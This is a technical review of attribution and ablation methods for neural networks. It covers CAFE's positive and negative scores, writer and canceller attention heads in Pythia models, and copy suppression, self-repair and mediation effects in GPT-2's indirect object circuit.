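A better rule for assigning each feature a single score wouldn't help. The output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so complete attributions must sum to zero, and any method that also treats the two features alike must give each of them zero. Yet changing either feature alone would flip the output from 1 to 0.

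### Two scores for each input

Dejl and colleagues propose CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations), a method that gives each input a positive and a negative score, with another pair for the biases. They first released the paper in October 2023 and published a substantially revised version in May 2025.

CAFE keeps two running totals at each neuron: P for everything that pushes the neuron's sum up from its baseline, and Q for everything that pushes it down. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the two, so a downward push becomes an upward one. At the nonlinear function, CAFE compares the output for P alone, for Q alone and for both together. A setting c, between 0 and 1, determines how much credit goes to effects that cancelled. For a ReLU with a baseline of zero and c = 1, the rule amounts to this:

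$$\mathrm{ReLU}(P - Q) = P - \min(P, Q)$$

The positive inputs get credit for P and the negative inputs for min(P, Q). The negative inputs can't get more than P because they can only remove what the positive inputs supplied.

One of the paper's examples is a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both are present, the sum is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. Gradient methods assign both symptoms a score of zero, as if the neuron did not use them. Dejl and colleagues report scores of +0.9 and −0.9 from CAFE. RevealCancel's formulas give +0.45 and −0.45, as does CAFE with c = 0.5.

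In the XNOR network, CAFE with c = 1 gives each input one score of +1 and one of −1, and gives the bias a score of +1. Across the two inputs, the scores sum to 0 (N) and their absolute values sum to 4 (G), which shows that the inputs mattered but their effects cancelled.

Applying the same rules to the min network gives i₁ scores of +5 and −5, and i₂ scores of +3 and 0. Adding each input's two scores gives 0 for i₁ and 3 for i₂, the same results as the gradient methods. On this example, CAFE improves on those methods only if the reader sees both scores for each input.

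Keeping cancelled effects also makes the scores more stable. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = 1, and x₂ rises from −1.01 to −0.99. The output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but multiplying each input by its slope changes the attributions for x₁ and x₂ from 0 and 0 to 1 and −0.99. With c = 1, CAFE's scores change only from 1 and −1 to 1 and −0.99.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

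To test whether CAFE recovers cancelled effects, Dejl and colleagues generated data in which each continuous feature had a binary partner that could switch it off. The target was the weighted sum of the features that remained on. If a feature would have contributed 2 but its partner had switched it off, they defined the correct attributions as +2 for the feature and −2 for the partner. They trained networks on this task and also built networks by hand to solve it exactly. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for networks with ReLU neurons, averaged over five datasets:

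| Method | Trained, 2 pairs | Trained, 5 pairs | Hand-built, 2 pairs | Hand-built, 5 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 3.18 | 2.06 | 3.31 | 2.18 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.59 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.13 | 1.66 | 1.09 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results are less impressive than they look because the experiment defines a correct answer by the convention that CAFE follows at c = 1. For the pair that would have contributed 2, the exact Shapley values are +1 and −1. Shapley value sampling, which estimates these values from many random orders, detects the conflict but must have about half the error of a method that returns zeros, which matches the results. The experiment still shows that integrated gradients misses these conflicts and that CAFE can find them in trained networks.

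The tests on real data don't depend on a chosen definition of the right answer. Dejl and colleagues used seven tabular datasets, including records of credit applications, Titanic passengers and intensive-care patients. They measured infidelity, the error in using the attributions to predict how the output will change when the inputs change. CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of comparable speed on all seven datasets for ordinary multilayer networks, and on five of the seven for a transformer designed for tabular data.

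Most of CAFE's gains were small. On the multilayer networks, with the smaller of two sizes of input change, infidelity fell from 13.81 for integrated gradients to 11.89 for CAFE on a dataset of home-equity loans, but only from 12.01 to 11.94 on the COMPAS criminal-justice data. The two methods tied on German credit data. Shapley value sampling, which is much slower on most of the datasets, did better than CAFE on the largest dataset, with an infidelity of 578 against CAFE's 606.

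These comparisons all use CAFE's combined score, which subtracts the negative part from the positive, because the other methods return only one number. They therefore test CAFE's rule for nonlinear functions but provide little evidence about whether reporting two scores is useful. The benchmarks also omit RevealCancel, the closest competitor, because the only available implementation was for an old version of TensorFlow that was incompatible with the rest of the software.

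One experiment does use the separate scores. Dejl and colleagues define a conflict score as the smaller of the total positive and total negative scores, which equals (G − |N|)/2, where G is gross attribution and N is net attribution. They trained an image classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other, that both indicated the same label. They then replaced the lower digit with either a random digit or a picture of clothing. The classifier's largest logit fell by a similar amount in both cases, but the conflict score rose more with the random digit, which could indicate a different label from the upper one. The score may therefore help explain why a model has become less confident, though Dejl and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

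They also estimate how common such conflicts are. On average, 49 percent of neurons in their multilayer networks and 30 percent in their transformers were inactive despite having non-zero inputs. But these percentages don't show how many of those neurons would have affected the prediction if one of their inputs had been absent.

### When the cancelled inputs are noise

A neuron can output zero because two informative inputs oppose each other, or because its inputs are only noise. Shrikumar and colleagues raise the objection that their own RevealCancel rule can assign importance to inputs in the second case. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 4), so it fires only when its summed input x exceeds 4, and noise gives it inputs of +5 and −3. The sum is 2, so the neuron outputs zero. Rescale gives both inputs zero, but RevealCancel gives them +0.5 and −0.5, because the positive input would have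 crossed the threshold on its own.

Pooling the inputs by sign makes this worse in large networks. Suppose a neuron has no threshold and 1,000 inputs, each contributing +0.1 or −0.1 at random. The positive contributions total about 50 and the negative ones about −50, but their sum will rarely exceed 7. When the neuron outputs zero, RevealCancel still assigns about 25 to the positive group and about −25 to the negative group. CAFE with c = 1 doubles both. These values describe how the neuron would respond if every negative input vanished and every positive one remained, which will practically never happen.

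Shrikumar and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their DNA experiment. Using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisier scores than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer near the output. The early, convolutional layers probably acted as motif detectors, and random stretches of DNA partly match many motifs. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. That experiment scored methods by how well they picked pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6.

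The later results for CAFE also fit the objection. Giving cancelled effects full credit (c = 1) worked best on the synthetic data, where every conflict was real by construction. On the real datasets, half credit (c = 0.5) generally had lower infidelity. On the Titanic data, full credit did worse than integrated gradients, at 5.26 against 4.82, while half credit matched it. Dejl and colleagues suggest that conflicts in real data are more complex and that scores which capture them are noisier. Oskin found heavy cancellation among neurons' inputs in a language model, which is another reason to expect that much of the cancelled total is not worth reporting one input at a time.

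CAFE can also credit a feature that never affects the output. The function ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always zero, because the inner neuron never outputs a negative number and so the outer one never receives a positive one. At x = 1, CAFE with c = 1 gives x a score of +1 and the bias −1. It applies its rule one neuron at a time, so it doesn't account for the fact that the positive total it passes to the outer neuron could never arrive there without the negative one. Integrated gradients gives x a score of zero, and always gives the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. CAFE gives up that guarantee to describe conflicts inside the network.

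Dejl and colleagues let users set c separately for each layer, low in early layers, where features are noisy, and higher in later ones. This is close to what Shrikumar and colleagues did by hand for DNA. Users can also choose c by measuring infidelity on held-out data, which penalises credit that predicts nothing. Neither method tests whether the conflict in a particular silent neuron is real, and the safest way to check that is to remove one of the opposing inputs and see whether the output changes.

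## Attention heads that support and suppress the same answer

Researchers can also show cancellation between whole components by removing opposing ones separately and then together. Wang (2026) did this in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* with attention heads that help language models pick up a rule from examples. In one model, removing eight heads made the correct answer less likely, and removing six others made it more likely. Removing all fourteen left the average score almost unchanged.

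### Function vectors

Language models can often work out a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. A head scored well if this made the correct answer more probable.

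In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the highest average scores to get the task's function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, averaged over six tasks such as naming antonyms and capital cities. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later removed the highest-scoring heads from twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters, which made the models much worse at learning from examples.

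Both the function vector and the effect of removing a group of heads are sums over heads. If some heads suppress the correct answer, either sum will understate the others' contribution. Earlier studies found individual heads like this in GPT-2 (negative name movers and copy-suppression heads), and Wang tested whether they are common.

### The rule-learning prompts

Each of Wang's prompts contains four examples, each with two numbers from 0 to 7 and a label, followed by a pair of numbers that the model has to label. One prompt is "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule is that the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7, so the correct answer is A.

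This prompt belongs to the hierarchical task, which has four possible rules: the first number is greater than 3, the second is greater than 3, the sum is greater than 7, or the two numbers are equal. In the modular task, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by a hidden number (2, 3, 5 or 7).

The examples do not always determine the answer. The four above also fit the rule that the second number is greater than 3, which would make the answer B. Even a perfect reasoner would get some of these prompts wrong, which may partly explain why the models' accuracy was only 55 to 61 percent when guessing gives 50.

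The main experiments tested two tasks on three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, for a total of six settings. The models had 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The readout in each setting is the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A shift of +0.29 nats multiplies the odds of the correct label by 1.34, enough to raise its probability from 50 to 57 percent.

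### How heads became writers or cancellers

Wang first screened every head by calculating its signed direct contribution to the readout on 192 prompts. Wang kept heads whose contributions were statistically distinguishable from what random labels would produce, and added the heads with the largest contributions in either direction.

The second step used 200 pairs of prompts with the same final numbers but different hidden rules. Path patching measured each head's direct effect as a share of the resulting change in the readout:

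$$\text{direct share} = \frac{\text{average change in the readout through the head's direct path}}{\text{average absolute value of the full change in the readout}}$$

A head with a share of at least +5 percent is a writer, and one with a share of −5 percent or lower is a canceller. Wang excluded the heads in between. The share's numerator is a net figure over prompt pairs, so the excluded heads could include one that strongly supports the correct label under one rule and opposes it under another.

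This produced 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head once for each setting in which it qualified. The hierarchical task on Pythia-410M had eight writers and six cancellers among the model's 384 heads. The modular task on Pythia-1B also had eight writers and six cancellers.

### Separate and joint removal

Wang then set the outputs of the writers alone, the cancellers alone, and both groups together to zero on 500 new prompts per setting. The table gives the average change in the readout in nats, followed by N, G and the cancellation ratio for the changes from zeroing each group alone. A group's contribution has the opposite sign to the effect of removing it, but this doesn't affect G or the ratio.

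| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | N | G | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | +0.04 | 0.54 | 14 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.40 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.55 | 2.4 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.78 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
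| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.36 | 0.62 | 1.7 |

An experimenter who removed the fourteen heads only as a group would reach opposite conclusions in the first and fifth rows. The group is clearly important in the modular task on Pythia-1B, because the writers far outweigh the cancellers, but it seems to do nothing on average in the hierarchical task on Pythia-410M.

The ratio of 14 is imprecise, and dividing G by the measured joint effect instead of N gives a ratio above 100. The amounts are clearer, with about half a nat of opposing effects and a net effect too small to matter.

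Some of this pattern follows from the method, because Wang sorted the heads by the sign of their direct effects. Removing the two groups would therefore be expected to move the readout in opposite directions. But the signs also held on new prompts and for total effects. Wang also shuffled the writer and canceller labels among the same heads 10,000 times. In five of the six settings, the real labels separated the two groups' effects more than the shuffled labels did in at least 95 percent of shuffles. The exception was the modular task on Pythia-1.4B.

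### Why near-additivity helps

In every row of the table, the joint effect is within 0.09 nats of the sum of the separate effects. Ablation effects are often less additive than this, because the remaining components can compensate for the ablated ones, as they did in Oskin's twelve-layer model. When that happens, it is hard to tell whether a small joint effect comes from cancellation or compensation.

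In the table, the cancellers push against the correct label largely independently of the writers. If they only reacted to the writers, removing them should have little effect once the writers are gone. But in the hierarchical task on Pythia-410M, removing the cancellers raises the readout by 0.29 nats with the writers present and by 0.25 nats with the writers absent (from −0.25 to 0.00). In the modular task on Pythia-1B, the increase is 0.21 nats in both cases.

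An earlier version of Wang's paper used a different comparison as its main evidence. It showed that removing both groups together moves the readout by less than the sum of the absolute values of their separate effects. This is a weak test because any two additive effects of opposite sign will pass it. In a control experiment, 46 of 60 comparison sets of other heads, also split by sign, passed too. A later version no longer emphasizes this shortfall and describes the effects as close to additive.

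The comparison heads' effects were also nearly additive. They were smaller and added up at least as closely in absolute terms, as one would expect from small changes to a network. Near-additivity makes the gross and net figures easy to interpret, but it doesn't show that the writers and cancellers form a matched pair of mechanisms.

### What the cancellers use from the prompt

A head could suppress the correct label by adding nearly the same vector on every prompt. To test this, Wang used value shuffling, which keeps a head's attention weights fixed but moves the vectors it mixes, called values, to different token positions. If the head's effect doesn't depend on what is at the positions it attends to, the shuffle should change little.

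In all six settings, shuffling removed 52 to 83 percent of the strongest canceller's direct contribution. In Pythia-410M, the strongest canceller was head 4 in layer 11 for both tasks. Its contribution in the hierarchical task shrank from −0.216 to −0.040, and almost all of its suppression came from the labels in the examples. It doesn't seem to depend on the strongest writer before it, since removing that writer changed its contribution by less than 0.01.

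Most of the other cancellers also depend on the examples, which account for most of the contribution in 20 of the 27. The other seven attend mainly to the start of the prompt or to formatting, and have weaker effects. Cancellers are therefore unlikely to be just a constant bias against one label. These results don't show what cancellers compute from the examples, or why training would produce heads that use evidence to suppress the answer it supports.

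### The same heads on other tasks

The roles depend on the task. Wang took the writers and cancellers from Pythia-410M and removed them while the model completed lists of antonyms or of countries and their capitals. The numbers below are changes in the correct word's logit:

| Heads selected on | Tested on | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical task | Antonyms | −0.48 | −1.56 | −2.00 |
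| Hierarchical task | Capitals | −0.52 | +0.14 | −0.37 |
| Modular task | Antonyms | −0.33 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Modular task | Capitals | −0.59 | +0.23 | −0.36 |

On capitals, both sets of cancellers still suppress the correct answer. On antonyms, the six cancellers from the hierarchical task have the strongest positive effect on the correct answer, three times that of the writers. Because these cancellers and the writers now push in the same direction, the cancellation ratio for the same fourteen heads, which was 14, falls to 1.

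Head 4 in layer 11 also changes sign on antonyms, but removing it alone lowers the correct logit by only 0.07. The reversal must therefore come mostly from the other five cancellers or from removing all six together. A label like "canceller" is thus incomplete without the task used to measure it.

### Accuracy

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2 to 7 percentage points. The gain was statistically distinguishable from zero only in the hierarchical task on Pythia-410M, where accuracy rose from 55 to 62 percent (the confidence interval for the gain was 1 to 13 points). The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the logit shifts are much stronger evidence.

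An accuracy gain from removing heads doesn't by itself show that those heads were suppressing the answer. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing a few heads with extreme attributions in a 15-billion-parameter model produced up to 271 more correct predictions on one task. Predictions improved whether the heads had the most positive or the most negative attributions. Removing more heads eventually made every correct prediction wrong.

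Two of Wang's accuracy results are hard to explain by opposition between the two groups. Removing the writers from Pythia-1B in the modular task cut accuracy from 55 to 32 percent. If this had only stopped the model from applying the rule, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 percent, since the labels are balanced. Removing the cancellers as well raised accuracy only to 39 percent, so something else in the damaged model was favouring the wrong label.

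In the modular task on Pythia-410M, removing both groups lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 15. Both can happen because the average readout depends on the size of the model's preference for the correct label, while accuracy depends only on its sign. Suppose an intervention changes the readouts on two prompts from +2.0 and −0.1 to +1.0 and +0.1. The average falls from 0.95 to 0.55, but the model now gets both prompts right instead of one. Readouts on individual prompts may likewise have changed in the hierarchical task on the same model, even though the average change was near zero.

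### Mean ablation and larger models

To avoid the unnatural states that zeroing can cause, Yin and Steinhardt replaced each head's output with its average. When Wang did this, the two groups still had opposite effects in all six settings, but their separate effects no longer summed as closely to the joint effect. In the hierarchical task on Pythia-410M, removing the writers changed the readout by −0.34 nats, removing the cancellers by +0.29, and removing both by −0.17. The complete cancellation seen with zeroing is therefore partly a product of the ablation method. In the same task on Pythia-1B, the separate effects summed to −0.16, while the joint effect was −0.34.

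The choice of thresholds seems to matter less. Raising or lowering any one of the main cutoffs by half, including the 5 percent rule for writers and cancellers, barely changed the overall results.

Wang also ran a simpler version of the test, using only mean ablation, in nine further settings. These covered Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-2-medium. The two groups had opposite effects in all nine, though in two settings one group's effect was not clearly different from zero. In seven of the nine, removing both groups changed the readout by no more than 0.03 nats. In GPT-2-medium, for example, removing the writers changed it by −0.33 nats, removing the cancellers by +0.38 and removing both by +0.03.

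Qwen2.5-1.5B also had a joint effect near zero (−0.03), but the separate effects of its two groups of heads were −0.44 and +0.11, which sum to −0.33. Cancellation between the groups can't explain the difference between −0.33 and −0.03, so the heads must interact with each other or with the rest of the network. All of these models are small by current standards, and none has been further trained to act as an assistant.

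### Whether these are function-vector heads

Wang argues that researchers usually choose function-vector heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its sign, and so mix writers and cancellers without noticing. Todd and colleagues, however, kept the heads with the highest average signed effects, so a head that consistently made the correct answer less likely would not have qualified. A head that suppressed the answer on one task could still qualify if it strongly supported the answer on another, because they averaged each head's score over tasks.

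Wang compared the writers and cancellers using a simpler ranking than their exact procedure, based on the absolute effect of removing each head alone. In the hierarchical task, the top 20 heads in each model included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. In the modular task, they included 16 of the 27 writers but only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Ranking by absolute value prevents opposing effects from cancelling, but it hides the direction in which each head pushes, and in both tasks it captured most of one group and missed nearly all of the other.

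Only a third of the writers and cancellers appeared in these top-20 lists. Wang selected heads for their direct effects, and evidently left out many with larger total effects. The experiments are good evidence that attention heads can oppose each other while a model applies a rule, but weaker evidence that the function vectors in earlier work contained such opposition.

Leaving the cancellers out of a function vector did not reliably improve it either. Adding a vector built only from the writers moved the readout further toward the correct label than adding the full vector did. But when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their task averages, using only the writers gave equal or lower accuracy than using the full set of heads in every setting.

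## Negative and backup heads in a GPT-2 circuit

Wang's writers and cancellers had nearly additive effects, so removing each group separately predicted the effect of removing both. Heads also oppose each other in the best-known circuit in a language model, but removing one head there changes what the others do, and a small net effect can have a cause other than contributions with opposite signs.

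Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers of twelve attention heads. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 percent of cases.

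### The roles of the heads

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together they find the names, discard the repeated one and copy the other.

Nine heads detect the repetition. Three of them, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Two previous token heads and four induction heads together detect it indirectly. The previous token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that John came just before it, and the induction heads attend to that record from the second "John".

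Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from John. Three name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy the name, which raises its logit. They are L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, numbered by layer and head from zero.

Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to the same name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction produces a high training loss.

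Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads by accident. To check for heads they had missed, they ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had begun to write the correct name, and the negative name movers had become less negative. From the heads with no other role in the circuit, they picked the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these resemble name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names equally, one copies John more strongly, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit.

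### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that L10H7, one of the negative name movers, does much the same thing on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

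The head's weights support this account. For about 85 percent of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For about 96 percent, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress strongly predicted earlier tokens. This changed the model's predictions by 23.1 percent as much as ablating the head's whole direct effect did, so they attribute the other 76.9 percent to copy suppression.

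On ordinary text, copy suppression reduces the model's prediction error. In the Mary and John sentences, the copied token is the right answer, so suppressing it counts as a negative contribution.

### Self-repair

Copy suppression also helps explain why ablating the name movers did so little damage. If no head writes "Mary", L10H7 has little to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks, which offsets part of the lost positive contribution. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

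McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's direct contribution before and after ablating the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the total change. That total is a net figure, so if some heads' contributions fell, the negative heads' share of all the increases would be lower. Backup heads, by contrast, raise a name's logit when they attend to it. They attend to it less while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are ablated.

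In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split self-repair on this task into additive parts. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 logits, the net response of all other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and the rescaling of the residual stream just before the logits for the remaining 0.14.

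They also found that larger Pythia models repaired less after losing the same direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the 410-million-parameter model, compensation exceeded the loss, leaving the logit difference 0.05 higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model has more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, about 25 percent of its logit difference, compared with 0.2 logits and 5 percent in the larger model.

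The other heads' responses may also partly cancel each other. In the 12-billion-parameter model, after a loss of about 0.85 logits, the remaining heads' direct contributions rose by a total of only 0.07. But when Gupta and colleagues froze the main responders at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. They suggest that decreases in some heads partly offset increases in others, but they have not tested this. Freezing a head also changes the input to later components, which could explain some of the gap between 0.07 and 0.30.

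Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no dormant mechanism switches on during self-repair. They varied the signal in an important component gradually, on a scale λ. At +1 the component has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. A later component's contribution E then approximately followed a straight line:

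$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope γ is the same with or without an intervention. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach in the indirect object circuit, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

This formula can describe both negative heads and backup heads. With own = 0 and γ = −1, a head contributes −1 in the intact model and 0 at the halfway point, like a negative name mover. With own = +1 and γ = −1, it contributes 0 in the intact model and +1 at the halfway point, like a backup head, whose zero would then be the sum of two opposite terms.

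Most of the evidence for the formula comes from another task, in which four larger models judged whether statements were true. In that task, 68 of 81 components had slopes reliably different from zero. But Ahmad and colleagues had picked components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion could be quite different among components in general.

### One head in four runs

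Self-repair makes a head's measured importance depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how this affects activation patching and used the indirect object circuit as their main test. They paired each of 1,000 clean prompts, a, with a corrupted prompt, a′, which uses the same sentence template with three unrelated names. The output Y is always the logit of the clean prompt's correct name minus the logit of its repeated name.

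For a head M, there are four possible runs:

| Head's output | Model runs on the clean prompt | Model runs on the corrupted prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the clean prompt | Y(a) | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| From the corrupted prompt | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′) |

Replacing the head's clean output with its corrupted one in the clean run, which researchers call noising, measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). Restoring its clean output in the corrupted run, or denoising, measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

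$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Each is the top entry minus the bottom entry in one column of the table. The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two columns:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} &= [Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))] - [Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')] \\
&= Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') \\
&= \mathrm{INT}
\end{aligned}$$

Therefore NIE = PIE + INT. This is true by definition, whatever the model.

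These terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, where "indirect" means that the change of prompt affects the output through the head. Both NIE and PIE therefore measure the head's total effect, despite their names. Usage varies, and Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for the quantity called PIE here.

The size of the interaction depends on how different the prompts are and on how the later layers combine their inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

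$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by another route. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. If the later layers only took a weighted sum of their inputs, H̄ would be zero and NIE would equal PIE.

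When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, NIE and PIE ranked GPT-2 small's heads in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When the corrupted prompt used three new names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15.

### The largest name mover

L9H9 has the highest PIE of all 144 heads. Its average values are

$$\mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT} = +2.575 - 2.281 = +0.294 = \mathrm{NIE}$$

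Restoring L9H9's output in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294 (the NIE). The NIE alone therefore captures about 11 percent of the effect the head can have on its own.

Copy suppression probably explains part of this gap. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain Mary's name, so when L9H9's restored output writes "Mary", L10H7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and can't suppress it in the usual way. In the clean run, L10H7 does suppress "Mary", and removing L9H9 weakens that suppression.

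PIE also depends on a context, namely a sentence about other people, so the word "pure" doesn't make it the head's true effect. The PIEs of the three name movers add up to 4.48, which is more than the model's typical logit difference of about 3.56, so they can't all be shares of that difference.

### Opposite signs and dependence on other heads

The sum +2.575 − 2.281 looks like the cancellations between writers and cancellers, but it describes something else. Three tiny networks show the difference. Each has two components, A and B, which output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

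| Network's output | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A | NIE of A plus NIE of B | Effect of removing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A − 0.9B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The larger of A and B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A × B | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

In the network A − 0.9B, the components have opposite signs. Each has the same effect whatever the other does, so the interaction is zero and the separate effects add up to the joint effect. Gross attribution reveals the cancellation because the effects' absolute values sum to 1.9.

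The network that returns the larger of A and B works like Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit with two interchangeable components. Nothing in it has a negative effect, yet A appears to have no effect in the clean run, and taking absolute values doesn't reveal its contribution. Conversely, in the product A × B, neither component has an effect without the other, so A has a PIE of zero.

The PIEs of L10H7 and L9H9 have opposite signs (−1.614 and +2.575). But the −2.281 in L9H9's calculation is the difference between L9H9's effects in two contexts rather than any head's contribution, and it would change with a different corrupted prompt. Putting +2.575 and −2.281 into the cancellation ratio formula would give 16.5, but this would not measure opposing contributions.

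The two phenomena can occur together. If a negative head reacts to a name mover, its contribution has the opposite sign to the name mover's, and it also makes the name mover's effect depend on context.

### Heads that each ranking misses

The values for nine of the circuit's heads show how far the rankings diverge:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
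| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
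| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 | 143 | 143 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 by PIE. By NIE, three of them rank 15, 20 and 21, which would still place them in a circuit of 26 heads, but the fourth, L9H0, falls to 128 and would be excluded.

L9H6 is a more serious case because it writes the correct name, yet its NIE ranks just above those of the two negative name movers. Removing either L9H6 or L10H7 improves the model's average score. L10H7 directly lowers the correct logit, so removing it helps. When L9H6 is removed, the outputs of other heads change in a way that more than makes up for its lost contribution.

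PIE misses different heads. The nine heads that detect the repeated name rank between 19th and 139th by PIE, so a 26-head circuit chosen this way would include only one of them, L5H5. By NIE, all nine are in the top 26. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, and restoring one of these heads can at most steer the name movers away from a position in the sentence. Since that prompt contains neither Mary nor John for the name movers to copy, this barely affects the difference between the two names' logits.

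The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects which heads look important. When the corruption only swaps the names, all four induction heads also fall outside the top 26 by NIE, including L5H5, which ranks second when the corruption uses three new names. Agreement with the published circuit is a slightly unfair test of PIE, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit by patching corrupted outputs into clean runs, as NIE does.

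Averaging over prompts also hides variation. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Removing all 144 heads

Interactions also occur between groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole groups with their values on the corrupted prompt and measured how far the logit difference fell:

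| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

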